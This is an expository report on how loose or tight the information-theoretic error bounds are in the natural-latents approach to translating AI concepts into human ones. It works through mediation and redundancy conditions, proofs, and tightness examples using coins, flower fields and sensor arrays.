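# Loose Worst-Case Information-Theoretic Bounds in AI Alignment Arguments

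## The argument that needs the bounds, and the quantities in it

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to act as people intend. Some of its theory uses information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty in bits. In these results, if some variables are nearly independent of one another, and others nearly determine one another, then anyone who knows one agent's concepts can nearly work out another agent's. Each "nearly" stands for a number of bits, and the theorem gives an inequality, or bound, that limits the last of these numbers in terms of the earlier ones. Many of the bounds are loose, meaning that the limit is far above the error that occurs in the cases people care about.

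The theorems are motivated by a translation problem. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents*, a tutorial, gives an example. Alice sorts a field of plants into tulips, which are red and under 1 metre tall, and sunflowers, which are yellower and over 1.25 metres. Bob sorts the same field into "Snarks" and "Boojums", with cut-offs at 1.2 and 1.34 metres and slightly different ranges of colour. Both predict the field well, and anyone who reads the two sets of definitions can match Snarks to tulips. But an AI system's internal categories have no written definitions, and a person who asks the system to grow as many tulips as possible would like to know that something inside it corresponds to tulips.

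Good predictions alone do not guarantee that one model's concepts can be translated into another's. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the point that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with entirely different internal parts. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find human-interpretable concepts inside neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite both facts and then look for conditions that guarantee translation.

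### The four premises

The observables, X1 to Xn, are the variables that both agents predict, such as a plant's height and colour. A latent, written Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly, such as the plant's species. Any rule that assigns probabilities to the values of Λ for each combination of values of the observables defines a latent.

1. Both agents assign the same probabilities to the observables.
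2. Their latents satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy, to within ε bits.
3. A theorem guarantees that anyone who knows one agent's latent has at most C × ε bits of uncertainty left about the other's, where C is a fixed factor or grows with the number of observables.
4. C × ε is small enough for people to use the translation.

Premise 2 is slightly stronger than a one-way translation requires. To express the person's concept in the AI system's terms, the person's latent must meet both conditions, but the system's latent only has to meet the mediation condition. If both latents meet both conditions, the translation works in both directions.

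Premises 1 and 2 are demanding factual claims about two agents and their world. A reader's review of the theory points out that both learners need the same or very similar low-level observations, and much the same beliefs about them. Premise 3 is mathematics, and a proof settles it. This report is about premise 4, which is easy to overlook because Wentworth and Lorell describe the theorems as "robust to approximation error". That description applies equally to a theorem with a factor of 2 and one with a factor of 1771. The larger factor comes from a computer-checked proof that Lorell published in *Redux* in August 2026, and others have since reduced it to 96. An error of a thousandth of a bit remains negligible when multiplied by 2, but multiplied by 1771 it grows to 1.8 bits, and a yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit.

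Premise 3 is an approximate implication, a type of statement that mathematicians study in its own right. *Approximate Implication for PGMs* (probabilistic graphical models) defines an approximate implication as an inequality h(τ) ≤ λh(Σ), where h(Σ) is the total error in the assumptions, h(τ) is the error in the conclusion, and λ is the approximation factor, called C in the argument above. Such an inequality always implies the exact theorem, because when the assumptions' error is zero, the conclusion's error, which cannot be negative, must also be zero. The converse needs proof, since an exact theorem does not by itself guarantee a finite λ.

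### Uncertainty in bits

A version of the flower field illustrates all five quantities that appear in these theorems. Height and colour are each divided into ten equally common bins. Plants in the five shortest bins always have one of the five reddest colours, and plants in the five tallest bins always have one of the five yellowest. Within each group, every pairing of height and colour is equally likely.

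**Entropy**, H(Y), is the average number of bits needed to state the value of Y using the best possible code. The formula is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y). Ten equally likely colours have an entropy of log2 10, or about 3.32 bits.

**Conditional entropy**, H(Y|X), is the average number of bits still needed to state Y once one knows X. A plant's height narrows the ten colours to five, which leaves log2 5, or 2.32 bits. A conditional entropy of zero would mean height determines colour.

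**Mutual information**, I(X;Y), is H(Y) − H(Y|X). In the flower field it is exactly 1 bit, because learning the height halves the number of possible colours. Learning the colour gives the same amount of information about the height.

**Conditional mutual information**, I(X;Y|Λ), is the information that X and Y still share once Λ is known. Suppose Λ is the species. If we know that a plant is a tulip, five colours are possible, and learning its height does not narrow them further, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

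**KL divergence**, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log2(P/Q), is the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with distribution Q when the truth is P. Suppose a forecaster knows how common each height and each colour is but treats the two as unrelated. The forecaster gives each of the 100 pairs probability 1/100, when in fact only 50 pairs occur, each with probability 1/50. The extra loss is log2 2, or 1 bit per plant. This equals the mutual information between height and colour, which is always the extra loss from treating the two as independent. The order of P and Q matters. Predicting a fair coin with a 90% forecast for heads adds 0.74 bits of loss per flip, while predicting a coin that lands heads 90% of the time with an even forecast adds 0.53.

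### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ. The mediation error is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the one that treats the observables as independent given Λ. For two observables it equals I(X1;X2|Λ). Species mediates perfectly in the flower field. Elsewhere the *Visual Guide* changes the distribution so that the same two-way label captures only part of what X and Y share. It describes the label as an approximate mediator if an error of 0.9 bits is small for one's purposes, so the term "approximate" is informative only when accompanied by the size of the error.

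Mediation alone is too easy to achieve. A latent that records the complete state of every observable mediates perfectly, because once it is known, the observables give no further information about one another. Redundancy rules this out by requiring that the latent contain only information the observables share. Under strong redundancy, each observable alone determines the latent up to ε bits, that is, H(Λ|Xi) ≤ ε for every i. Under weak redundancy, all the observables but one together determine the latent up to ε bits, whichever one is left out. A constant trivially satisfies either version because it contains no information, but it fails mediation whenever the observables depend on one another. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or approximately.

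Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, thermometers in two well-separated chunks give nearly the same reading, so the temperature is strongly redundant. It also mediates between the chunks. Given the temperature, the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk reveal almost nothing about those in the other, because chaotic motion has wiped out the detailed connections.

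Flips of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, so mediation is exact. But *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) argues that three flips have no natural latent under strong redundancy. One flip carries at most one bit, so a latent that every flip determines can hold at most one bit, and to hold anything it would have to be equivalent to the first flip. The other two flips do not determine the first, and they are not independent given it. With 1000 flips, weak redundancy holds, since 999 of them give almost the same estimate of the bias as all 1000. Strong redundancy still fails for single flips. The usual remedy is to treat the first 500 flips as one observable and the last 500 as another, since either half gives a decent estimate of the bias.

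Strong and weak redundancy can differ greatly. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) has a test case with 24 noisy readings of one underlying number, where the noise in each reading is half as large as the spread of the number. Leaving out one reading loses 0.03 bits of information about the number, while keeping only one loses 2.14 bits. Everyday concepts often fall between the two conditions. Under *The Concepts*, a commenter objected that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. The reply agreed that strong redundancy over atoms is too strict and weak redundancy too lenient, since one could drop far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. It called the right intermediate condition an active topic of research.

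The guarantee requires a concept to be redundant, which Wentworth and Lorell prove in two lines. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, because X2 reveals nothing more about X1 once X1 is known, so X1 must determine Alice's latent. Bob could equally use X2, so X2 must determine it too, which makes her latent strongly redundant over the two observables.

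### Latents with noise and latents without

So far the redundancy conditions have required the observables to pin the latent down. An older version of the theory, which its authors now call stochastic, asks for less: each observable must give as much information about the latent as all the observables together would. For two observables this means that I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2) are small. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered an illustration. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, and yet does not know the temperature. Temperature here is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is coarser, roughly whether it is cold enough for the mirror to fog, and either sign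 reveals it. (The example works only if fog and goose pimples set in at about the same temperature, as another reader noticed.)

The deterministic error is the stochastic error plus the uncertainty about the latent that remains once X1 and X2 are both known: H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2). That remaining uncertainty can be noise unrelated to the observables. For example, the bias of a coin is a stochastic natural latent over many flips, and so is the bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future day. Two stochastic natural latents therefore carry nearly the same information about the observables but need not determine each other. Deterministic natural latents are better suited to the translation argument because any two of them determine each other, up to the error terms.

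The coin's bias has to be rounded to serve as a deterministic latent, because more flips keep adding information about its exact value. Doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about √2, and log2 √2 is one half. The second 500 flips therefore add about half a bit about the exact bias, and so does the second half of a million. This explains why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) repeatedly says "to reasonable precision" when it calls the bias a deterministic latent. The exact share of heads in all 1000 flips cannot replace the bias. That share and 999 of the flips together determine the last flip, so the flips are not independent given the share, and the 999 flips alone leave about 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the share. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) describes this as the place where the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents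 tend to occur.

### Why the theory had to survive approximation

John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed the theory since 2023, at first in posts on the forum LessWrong. They opened *The Math* by saying that the new framework handled approximation well, "which was a major piece missing previously". *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* had already complained that his earlier "telephone theorem", about the information that survives a long chain of variables, had content only in the infinite case, and that this content was not the limit of anything sensible in finite cases. In a reply posted with the review, the writer, apparently Wentworth, admitted that he had underestimated how hard the extension to finite approximations would be.

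Without approximation, the theory would apply to almost nothing. Exact redundancy over two observables means that some function of X1 equals some function of X2 with probability 1. If every combination of values has a probability above zero, the only functions that always agree are constants. A constant mediates between two observables only if they are independent. Two chunks of real gas are not exactly independent given their temperature, and two thermometers can always disagree by chance. Every physical example of a natural latent is therefore approximate, so any real application has an ε and must address premise 4.

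### Worst-case, loose, tight and vacuous

These four words describe different things, though people often use them as if they were degrees of one complaint. An everyday bound shows the differences. If fifty alarms each have a 1% chance of going off by mistake on a given night, the chance that at least one does is at most 50 × 1%, or 50%.

This bound is worst-case because it holds however the alarms depend on one another. It is also tight, because the true figure is exactly 50% if no two alarms ever go off on the same night, so no proof can lower the bound for alarms in general. It may still be loose for a particular building. If all fifty alarms share a faulty power supply and always go off together, the true figure is 1%. With 200 alarms, the same formula gives 200%, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Most early generalization bounds for neural networks, which cap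 a trained model's error on new data, were vacuous in the same way and allowed error rates above 100%.

A better proof may improve a loose bound that nobody has shown to be tight, but improving a tight bound requires a further assumption. Assuming the fifty alarms are independent, for example, would lower the figure to about 40%.

Bounds in bits work the same way, except that the maximum is the latent's entropy instead of 100%. A yes-or-no latent has at most 1 bit of entropy, so a guarantee of "at most 3 bits" adds no information.

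Wentworth and Lorell work through a case at the other end of the range. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1000 times and records whether heads or tails won, then does the same with a second batch. All biases are equally likely beforehand. Given the second batch, the winner of the first has an entropy of 0.058 bits, which is the ε of premise 2. The theorem doubles this, so the winner of the first batch has an entropy of at most 0.12 bits given the coin's true bias. A more careful version of the proof gives a bound of 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation puts the true value near 0.04 bits. The theorem's bound is about three times too high, but it is still informative because the winner has an entropy of one bit when the bias is unknown.

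The theorems are worst-case in the sense that they hold for every distribution that meets their conditions. But they bound an average over outcomes, so the uncertainty for a particular outcome can exceed the bound. Nearly all of Carol's 0.058 bits come from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the winner is hard to predict. If her coin is fair, knowing its bias leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the winner of the first batch. The bound of 0.12 still holds because it applies to the average over all coins.

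## How errors add up with two observables

Carol's bound of 0.12 bits comes from a theorem about two latents over the same pair of observables, X1 and X2. Call Alice's latent Λ' and Bob's latent Λ. Three errors enter the theorem:

- m = I(X1;X2|Λ), the mediation error of Bob's latent
- r1 = H(Λ'|X1), the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given the first observable
- r2 = H(Λ'|X2), the same for the second observable

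Wentworth and Lorell prove that H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ m + 2r, where r is the larger of r1 and r2. If all three errors are at most ε, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most 3ε bits of uncertainty left about Alice's, so the factor C in premise 3 is 3. Intuitively, Bob's latent must contain whatever X1 and X2 have in common, because otherwise X1 and X2 would still be dependent given that latent. Alice's latent contains only what X1 and X2 have in common, so Bob's latent must contain Alice's.

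### A proof in two lines

The proof uses the chain rule, by which the information in several variables is the information in the first plus whatever each later one adds. The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ' into a part that X1 would remove and a part that X1 would leave:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|Λ,X1) ≤ I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1)

The inequality holds because a person who knows only X1 is at least as uncertain as one who knows both X1 and Λ. The second line limits the information term that is left over:

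I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|Λ,X2) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2)

Λ' and X2 together contain at least as much information about X1 as Λ' alone. The chain rule splits this information into what X2 contains about X1 and what Λ' adds once X2 is known. The second part is at most the uncertainty about Λ' that remains given X2. Substituting the second line into the first gives H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ m + r1 + r2, which is slightly stronger than the published form.

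Each inequality gives something away, and the bound exceeds the true value by exactly the sum of four quantities:

- I(Λ';Λ|X1), what Bob's latent would add about Alice's for someone who already knows X1
- I(Λ';Λ|X2), the same for someone who already knows X2
- I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ'), the dependence between the observables that remains given both latents
- H(Λ'|Λ,X1,X2), any noise in Alice's latent that nothing else resolves

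Bob's mediation error can make the bound very loose, because the bound includes all of it, even when the dependence his latent misses is unrelated to Alice's concept. Suppose that in the flower field wet soil makes plants of both species taller and paler, so that height and colour share 0.3 bits of information even given the species. If Alice and Bob both use species as their latent, the translation is perfect, but the bound is still 0.3 bits.

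The inequality is standard in information theory. Matveev and Romashchenko (2025), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, call it a "well-known Shannon-type inequality", meaning one that follows from entropies and mutual informations being nonnegative. They also point out that the simplest version, without Λ, discards the last two of the four quantities above. The redundancy condition also appears in older work. *Conditionally independent random variables* recounts how Ahlswede, Gács, Körner and others studied extracting "common information" from two sequences, that is, a variable with little entropy left given either one.

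The theorem makes no assumption about how the two agents' latents are related. Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 version needed one because it used stochastic latents, for which the observables only have to give the same information about the latent. They describe the kind of case they had to rule out, in which Bob's latent is a random bit unrelated to the observables and Alice's latent records whether that bit matches some bit of X1. Neither observable alone reveals anything about Alice's latent, so they trivially give the same information about it. Yet anyone who knows both latents can work out the bit of X1, so Alice's latent contains information about the observables that Bob's lacks. The 2025 version excludes this case automatically because r1 and r2 are each a full bit.

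### Proofs drawn as graphs

Wentworth and Lorell reach the bound by a different method, in which each step of the proof is a graph called a Bayes net. The graph has one node for each variable, and arrows into each node from the variables that a forecaster uses to predict it. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, which sets out the method, starts with a distribution and uses the graph to make a claim about it, whereas statisticians usually use a Bayes net to define a distribution. The claim is that a forecaster who predicts each variable only from those with arrows into it loses no bits. If this is only approximately true, the graph's error is the number of bits the forecaster loses, which is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the one the graph implies.

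The mediation condition is the graph X1 ← Λ → X2, and its error is m. The redundancy condition is the graph Λ' ← X1 → Λ', which contains two copies of the same variable. A forecaster who follows this graph predicts both copies from X1, even though the second always equals the first. The graph's error, r1, is therefore the average loss from predicting the second copy, H(Λ'|X1), which is zero only if X1 determines Λ'.

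The proof then takes three steps.

1. Start from X1 ← Λ → X2, with error m.
2. Attach a copy of Λ' to X1 and another to X2, which gives Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'. The error is now at most m + r1 + r2.
3. In this graph every path between the two copies runs through Λ, so the copies are independent given Λ. That is the graph Λ' ← Λ → Λ', whose error is H(Λ'|Λ).

Step 2 uses a rule that Wentworth and Lorell call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, we can attach a copy of Y to X in any graph and add at most ε bits of error. The exact added error is the information Y shares with the rest of the graph given X, which the lemma bounds by the total uncertainty about Y given X. This step is also why the theorem needs two observables. A reader asked whether one would be enough, and the reply was that a single observable leaves nowhere to attach the second copy, so Λ never mediates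 between the two copies.

Step 3 adds no error, because of the transfer rule. If a distribution Q fits a graph exactly, and predicting with Q loses at most ε bits when the truth is P, then P fits the graph to within ε bits. For example, if treating the rolls of a slightly irregular die as fair and independent loses at most ε bits, the real rolls are independent to within ε bits. So if every distribution that fits one graph exactly also fits a second exactly, the second graph's error is no larger than the first's. Such steps still need care. An early list of them in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* included reordering any fully connected group of variables. That rule turned out to be false in general, though it holds if no arrows enter the group from outside.

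Longer proofs also need to merge graphs, which they do with the Frankenstein rule. The rule applies to graphs over the same variables if those variables can be listed in an order where no arrow in any of the graphs points backwards. Each variable in the merged graph can then take its incoming arrows from any one of the original graphs. The merged graph's error is at most the sum of the original graphs' errors.

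Adding the two graphs' errors can give a looser bound than necessary. A graph's error is the sum of one term for each variable, and the new graph uses only one of the old terms for each. For example, the first graph's error might be 0.08 bits at variable B and 0.02 at C, and the second's 0.03 at B and 0.07 at C. A new graph that takes B's arrows from the second graph and C's from the first has an error of 0.05 bits, but adding the two graphs' total errors gives a bound of 0.2 bits. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* calls this "over-counting" and gives a term-by-term version for when each variable has a separate limit.

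With the simple rules, no step lowers the total, and every step that merges graphs or attaches a variable adds to it. A longer proof of the same fact therefore tends to give a larger bound. For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Dora all have natural latents with errors of at most ε. Applying the theorem directly to Alice and Dora gives a bound of 3ε. Translating Dora's latent into Bob's, and then Bob's into Alice's, gives 3ε for each stage and 6ε in total, although Alice's and Dora's latents are the same in both cases.

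KL divergence is additive, so the error of a whole graph is the sum of the errors of its parts. Another reader of Wentworth and Lorell asked what the proofs would need from a different measure of error, and was told that additivity is the main thing anyone using another measure would have to work around.

### The coin example in full

In Carol's case, X1 and X2 are the two batches of 1000 flips, Λ is the coin's bias, and Λ' is the winner of the first batch. Mediation is exact, so m = 0. The first batch determines its own winner, so r1 = 0, which leaves only r2 to calculate.

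Since all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch is equally likely to contain any number of heads from 0 to 1000. Each possible count leaves a range of plausible biases, and averaging over that range gives the probabilities for the first batch. If the second batch had 500 heads, heads and tails are equally likely to have won the first, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If it had 530, there is about a 9% chance that tails won the first, which leaves 0.42 bits. With 600 heads, the uncertainty is practically zero. Wentworth and Lorell's published script goes through all the pairs of counts, about a million of them, and computes an average of 0.058 bits.

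The published theorem's bound includes this error twice. Wentworth and Lorell leave the more careful version as an exercise. The solution is to give each copy of Λ' its own error, so r2 counts once and r1 adds nothing.

The true value can be computed directly, without the theorem. For a coin with bias b, let q be the probability of at least 500 heads in 1000 flips (the script counts a tie as a win for heads). The uncertainty about the winner is then −q log2 q − (1−q) log2(1−q) bits, and averaging this over all b from 0 to 1 gives 0.041 bits.

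The same calculation for batches of a million flips shows how the comparison changes with more data:

| | 1000 flips per batch | 1,000,000 flips per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Published bound, m + 2r | 0.12 bits | 0.0037 bits |
| Separate errors, m + r1 + r2 | 0.058 bits | 0.0018 bits |
| True value, H(Λ'\|Λ) | 0.041 bits | 0.0013 bits |

All three figures shrink together, and the published bound stays about 2.8 times too high. A factor of 2 comes from counting r2 twice, and the remaining factor of about √2 comes from replacing the bias with a batch of flips. If the coin is near fair and Carol knows its exact bias, the number of heads in the first batch varies by about 16 either way by chance. If she has only seen the second batch, her estimate of the bias adds the same amount of chance variation, which brings the combined variation to about 22. The winner is therefore in doubt over a range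 √2 times as wide. Three of the four quantities that the proof drops are zero here, and the fourth, I(Λ';Λ|X2), accounts for the whole gap of 0.017 bits between 0.058 and 0.041.

### Why the factor of 2 cannot be smaller

No proof could replace 2r with a smaller bound that holds for every distribution. Carol's case does not show this, but another example does. Let X1 and X2 be independent variables with ε bits of entropy each, and let Alice's latent be the pair of them. Knowing one observable leaves ε bits of uncertainty about the pair, so r1 = r2 = ε. Bob's latent can be a constant, which mediates perfectly because the observables are already independent. A constant gives no information about the pair, so H(Λ'|Λ) = 2ε, which equals the bound.

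Alice's latent has only 2ε of entropy in this example, so the bound is vacuous as well as tight. But the factor of 2 is also necessary for concepts with real content. Suppose that in the original flower field the height record also includes whether the stem is broken, and the colour record includes whether the petals are bleached. Each kind of damage affects 1% of plants, independently of everything else. Alice's latent is the species together with both kinds of damage, and Bob's is the species alone. Each record determines the species and one kind of damage, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other kind. Bob's label still mediates perfectly between the records, but it leaves both kinds of damage undetermined, which is 0.16 bits of uncertainty. Both latents are natural, and Alice's carries more than a bit of information, yet the uncertainty that remains about it given Bob's label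 is exactly the bound of 2ε.

The factor of 1 on the mediation error also cannot be smaller. If X1, X2 and Alice's latent are all the same fair coin flip and Bob's latent is a constant, then m is 1 bit, r is zero, and Alice's latent has 1 bit of uncertainty.

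## How the error grows with the number of variables

Real systems have far more than two observables. A photograph, for example, has millions of pixels. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem for any number of observables, X1 to Xn. Bob's latent Λ makes all n observables nearly independent. Leaving out any single observable barely changes the information the observables give about Alice's latent Λ'. Bob's latent then contains nearly all the information that Alice's carries about the observables. But Wentworth and Lorell call the error bound "somewhat unimpressive, since it scales with the system size".

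Whether the error has to grow depends on the redundancy condition. In March 2025 Wentworth and Lorell illustrated redundancy with a picture of a bike whose colour a viewer can still tell with any one pixel hidden, which is weak redundancy. By September they were using the same example for strong redundancy, where any one small patch of the picture reveals the colour. Under strong redundancy, the bound does not grow with the number of variables.

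### When one observable is enough

Under strong redundancy, H(Λ'|Xi) ≤ ε for every i. One can therefore pick any two observables, ignore the rest and apply the two-observable theorem:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(Xi;Xj|Λ) + 2ε

The error bound does not depend on n, the number of variables. The ignored observables do not have to be redundant. For example, two patches of the bike's frame are enough, even though a patch of sky shows no paint.

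Extra observables can lower the bound, because there are more pairs to choose from. For n observables, the mediation error m is the total correlation given Λ, ΣH(Xi|Λ) − H(X1,...,Xn|Λ). If we split the observables into n/2 pairs, the information shared within the pairs adds up to at most m, so at least one pair shares at most 2m/n bits. With a million observables and a mediation error of 1 bit, some pair shares at most 0.000002 bits.

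The choice of pair matters most when m grows with the system. Suppose a million sensors are in a row, each sharing 0.001 bits with the next given Λ, and sensors further apart are related only through those in between. Then m is about 1,000 bits, and m + 2ε looks too large to be useful. But the two sensors at the ends share at most 0.001 bits given Λ, and usually far less, so a bound that uses only those two is barely above 2ε. The gas example specifies well-separated chunks for the same reason.

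### When it takes all the others

Weak redundancy only requires that H(Λ'|X¬i) ≤ ε, where X¬i stands for all the observables except Xi. Two observables may now reveal very little about Alice's latent, so the proof has to use all n. Let X be the full record of every observable, and suppose that X determines Λ'. (Noise in Λ' does not make the final bound any worse.) The proof has three steps:

1. H(Λ'|Λ) = H(X|Λ) − H(X|Λ,Λ')
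2. H(X|Λ,Λ') ≥ ΣH(Xi|X¬i,Λ,Λ')
3. H(Xi|X¬i,Λ,Λ') ≥ H(Xi|X¬i,Λ) − H(Λ'|X¬i)

Step 1 measures what Alice's latent adds to Bob's by how much it reduces the uncertainty about the record. Step 2 holds because the uncertainty about the whole record is at least the sum of the private parts, meaning the part of each observable that the others do not reveal. In step 3, learning Λ' can reveal no more about Xi than the bits of Λ' that X¬i had left open. Together they give

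H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ d + ΣH(Λ'|X¬i) ≤ d + nε, where d = H(X|Λ) − ΣH(Xi|X¬i,Λ)

Here d is the dual total correlation given Λ, which is the joint entropy of all the observables given Λ, minus the sum of each observable's entropy given Λ and the other observables. For two observables, d and m both equal I(X1;X2|Λ), and the bound is the familiar m + r1 + r2. The same steps work for the stochastic latents of the 2023 theorem, with I(Λ';Xi|X¬i) in place of H(Λ'|X¬i).

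With more observables, d and m can differ widely. Suppose Λ is constant and the observables are ten copies of one fair coin flip. Then m is 9 bits, because treating the copies as independent counts an extra bit for every copy after the first, while d is only 1 bit. Now suppose the observables are ten fair bits that are random except that the number of ones is always even. Any nine of them are independent and determine the tenth, so m is 1 bit. But d is 9 bits, because no observable contains information that is missing from the other nine.

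In general d is at most (n−1)m, and the even-number example reaches this limit. The bound under weak redundancy, written in terms of the ordinary mediation error, is therefore (n−1)m + nε, so both error terms grow with the number of observables.

### Why no proof can remove the growth

Suppose there are n independent observables with ε bits of entropy each, and Alice's latent is the whole record of them. Without one observable, ε bits of uncertainty about the record remain, so the weak-redundancy error is ε. Bob's latent can be a constant because the observables are independent. A constant gives no information about the record, so all nε bits of uncertainty remain, and the bound is exact.

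For example, suppose each of a million machines has a warning light that is independently on with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. Each light has an entropy of about 0.001 bits. Alice's latent is the list of lights that are on. Someone who has checked all the lights but one has only about 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the list. But a typical list has about 67 entries, and someone who has only Bob's constant needs about 1,000 bits to specify the list.

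The result also holds when Bob's latent isn't empty. Suppose every machine also displays the same factory-wide setting, Alice's latent is the setting and the list, and Bob's is the setting alone. Both latents mediate perfectly and satisfy weak redundancy to within 0.001 bits, but Bob's leaves 1,000 bits of Alice's undetermined.

The factor of n−1 on the mediation error is also unavoidable. An example with a million bits shows this. The first 999,999 are independent coin flips, and the last is a parity bit that makes the number of ones even. Alice's latent is again the whole record, and any 999,999 of the bits determine it, so ε is zero. Bob's latent is a constant, with a mediation error of 1 bit. Both count as natural latents under weak redundancy, with a total error of 1 bit between them, yet the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is 999,999 bits, which is n−1 times the mediation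 error.

Strong redundancy excludes all these cases. Knowing one warning light leaves nearly all of the 1,000 bits unknown, and knowing one bit of the parity record leaves 999,998 bits unknown.

### One coin, several ways

The same data can give a useless bound or a good one, depending on what counts as an observable. Suppose someone flips a coin 2,001 times, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Alice's latent is the majority outcome, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Bob's latent is the coin's bias, which mediates perfectly, so only the redundancy errors matter.

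If each flip is an observable, strong redundancy fails. A single flip matches the majority about 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Doubling this gives a bound of 1.62 bits, which is more than the majority's total entropy of 1 bit.

Weak redundancy holds very well, with an error of exactly 1/2001 of a bit. The other 2,000 flips settle the majority unless they split 1,000 to 1,000. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 is equally likely, so the probability of a tie is 1/2001. After a tie, the last flip is equally likely to land either way, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The bound multiplies the error by 2,001, which gives exactly 1 bit, so it is vacuous. More flips do not help, because for any odd n the error is 1/n of a bit and the bound is still 1 bit.

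If the first 1,000 flips are one observable and the remaining 1,001 are another, either half leaves about 0.029 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority, so the bound is 0.058 bits. The true value, found by averaging the uncertainty about the majority over all biases, is 0.029 bits.

| What counts as an observable | Error for each | Bound on H(Λ'\|Λ) |
|---|---|---|
| A single flip, used alone | 0.81 bits | 1.62 bits |
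| A single flip, left out | 0.0005 bits | 1 bit |
| One of 100 equal groups, left out | 0.0029 bits | 0.29 bits |
| One of ten equal groups, left out | 0.0097 bits | 0.10 bits |
| One of two halves, left out | 0.029 bits | 0.058 bits |
| True value | | 0.029 bits |

Leaving out smaller groups makes each error smaller, but there are more errors, so their total rises. With two million flips, the bound is 0.0018 bits when the flips are split into two halves, but still 1 bit when they are left out one at a time.

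The flip-by-flip bound is loose because it counts one rare event many times. A single flip can decide the majority only if the final count is 1,001 to 1,000, which happens about once in a thousand runs. In such a run, all 1,001 flips on the winning side are decisive. The bound adds up their errors as if they occurred in different runs, much as the sum for the fifty alarms overstates the risk when they share a power supply. The million warning lights, by contrast, are independent, so each adds its own 0.001 bits.

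### What grouping assumes

Wentworth and Lorell recommend splitting 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias into two halves, because they consider the bound from single rolls "quite poor". (Their September 2025 paper defines redundancy in the strong sense, but this example still leaves out one roll at a time, which is the weak condition. That is why the paper still warns about a bound that scales with n.)

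The proof for n observables also covers the cases between two halves and n single observables. Divide the observables into k groups, and suppose that the concept remains known to within ε bits when one leaves out any one group. The proof then works with groups in place of single observables:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ (k−1)m + kε

With two groups this is m + 2ε, and with n groups it is the earlier bound. So the growth depends on what share of the observables one can do without, not on their number. If a concept can be identified without any given tenth of the observables, ten groups are enough, and the factor on ε is 10 whether there are a thousand observables or a billion. People can usually recognise a dog when a fence hides half of it, even though they couldn't recognise it from a single atom, so a factor of 2 may be realistic for many everyday concepts.

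If Bob's latent makes the individual observables independent to within m bits, it also makes the groups independent to within m bits, so grouping requires nothing new of Bob. It does place a stronger condition on Alice's concept, and someone has to check that the concept meets it. The list of warning lights doesn't meet it. Half of the lights leave 500 bits of the list undetermined, so the bound for two halves is 500 + 500 bits, the same 1,000 as before.

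The division also has to suit the concept. Suppose exactly two of a million observables contain a copy of it, so the concept can still be recovered if any one observable is lost. A split that puts one copy in each half gives an excellent bound. But a random split puts both copies in the same half about half the time, and the bound is then useless because the other half contains no information about the concept.

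For some concepts, no division into two groups works. Suppose there are three independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off. The first sensor records switches A and B, the second B and C, and the third A and C. Alice's latent is the state of all three switches. Any two sensors determine it, so weak redundancy is exact, and the three-observable theorem gives a bound of zero whenever Bob's latent mediates exactly. But any division into two groups leaves one sensor by itself, and that sensor misses a switch. The two-group bound is therefore 1 bit, which is worse than the bound without grouping.

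In the switch example, each piece of information is shared by only some of the observables. Much of the information in real data is also shared this way. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph share details of texture that distant pixels do not. To mediate between all the pixels, a single latent would have to include every such detail, and then neither half of the photograph alone would determine it.

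### Condensation: many latents with different scopes

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) has a similar aim to the theory of natural latents, but describes data with many latents at once. Each latent has a scope, the set of observables it helps to explain. In the switch example, switch A's scope would be the first and third sensors.

Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. A good set of notebooks minimizes the total text the clerk has to fetch, whatever the visitor asks.

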